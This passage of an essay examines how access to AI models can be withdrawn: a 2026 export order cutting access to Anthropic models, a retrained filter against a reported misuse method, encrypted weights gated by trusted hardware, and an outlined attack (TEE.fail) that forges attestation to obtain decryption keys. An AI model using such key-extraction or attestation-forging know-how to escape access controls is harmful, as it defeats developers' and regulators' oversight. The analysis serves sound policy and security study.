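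Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

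The department did this in an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

Treating remote access as an export was also new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. That position matches the technical difference between querying a model and having a copy. The June order applied export law to queries, the kind of access a developer can withdraw.

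Restoring access took much longer than withdrawing it. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The new filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, so customers did not get back quite the same access.

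### Weights that need permission to run

Some people would like to give users a model's weights and still be able to withdraw them. The usual proposal relies on processors with a protected mode, which is meant to hide a program's memory even from the machine's owner. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes the encrypted file.
2. The user's processor sends a signed statement proving that it is genuine and running approved software in protected mode.
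3. The developer's server checks the statement and sends a decryption key that only the protected software can read.
4. The software decrypts the weights and runs the model.
5. The key expires after a fixed time, and the processor has to ask for another.

The developer withdraws access to the model by refusing to issue the next key, so the delay depends on how long each key lasts. A key that lasts a day lets users work through short outages, but a program making five calls a second could make up to 432,000 more calls after the developer decides to withdraw access.

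Much of the hardware exists. Nvidia's data-centre processors have offered a protected mode since the H100, mainly so that companies can run sensitive work on machines that somebody else controls. But the developer would be relying on the hardware to withstand attacks by its own owner. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel processors use to prove they are in protected mode. With such a key, an attacker could make an unprotected computer pass the check in step 2 and receive the decryption key.

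Anyone who extracts the weights from protected hardware once can run them without requesting another key, and can publish them. Protected hardware is therefore a reasonable extra barrier for a model that the developer could tolerate leaking, but a poor basis for distributing one whose release would be dangerous.

A smaller version may be more practical. Protected hardware could hold the secret key that unlocks the private ability in El Feghali and colleagues' public model. Withdrawing the key would then remove that ability while the public model kept working, but anyone who had already extracted the key would keep the ability.

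### Depending on access that someone can end

The power to withdraw a model is a risk to people who depend on it. A researcher halfway through an experiment cannot simply switch to another model, and a company may have built its product around one. Supporters of open weights value downloaded models partly because nobody can take them away. Protected hardware would remove that benefit even if it worked perfectly, because users would need the developer's permission to keep running the model on their own machines.

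The June withdrawal illustrates this objection. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported criticism from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation. One customer, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal powers. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent process set out in statute. Its customers could reasonably ask for something similar when Anthropic ends their access.

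One reply is that a grantor can withdraw only some access. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a customer whose software could switch models lost quality but not the whole service. Revoking one agent's token, or one feature, would disrupt even less. This works when the grantor can tell which access is causing the problem, but Anthropic could not distinguish users by nationality.

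Another remedy is to give notice before withdrawing access. A developer could guarantee access for a fixed period and promise to end it early only for listed reasons, such as a stolen key. Notice makes sense when a model is getting old, but it would be a mistake when someone is using the access to attack a power grid, because the attacker would get the warning too. Weak models need neither remedy, since developers can publish their weights and give up the ability to revoke access.

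The outside evaluator has the strongest claim to protection, because the developer it is investigating can also revoke its access. If the evaluator finds signs of dishonesty on day 12, the developer has a motive to end the grant early. The two could agree that a third party holds the capability to revoke access for the full 30 days, while the developer holds a weaker one that can only pause access for 24 hours, which is long enough to deal with a stolen key. The developer could still shut down its own server, but that would break a written agreement, and the evaluator could report the breach along with its findings.
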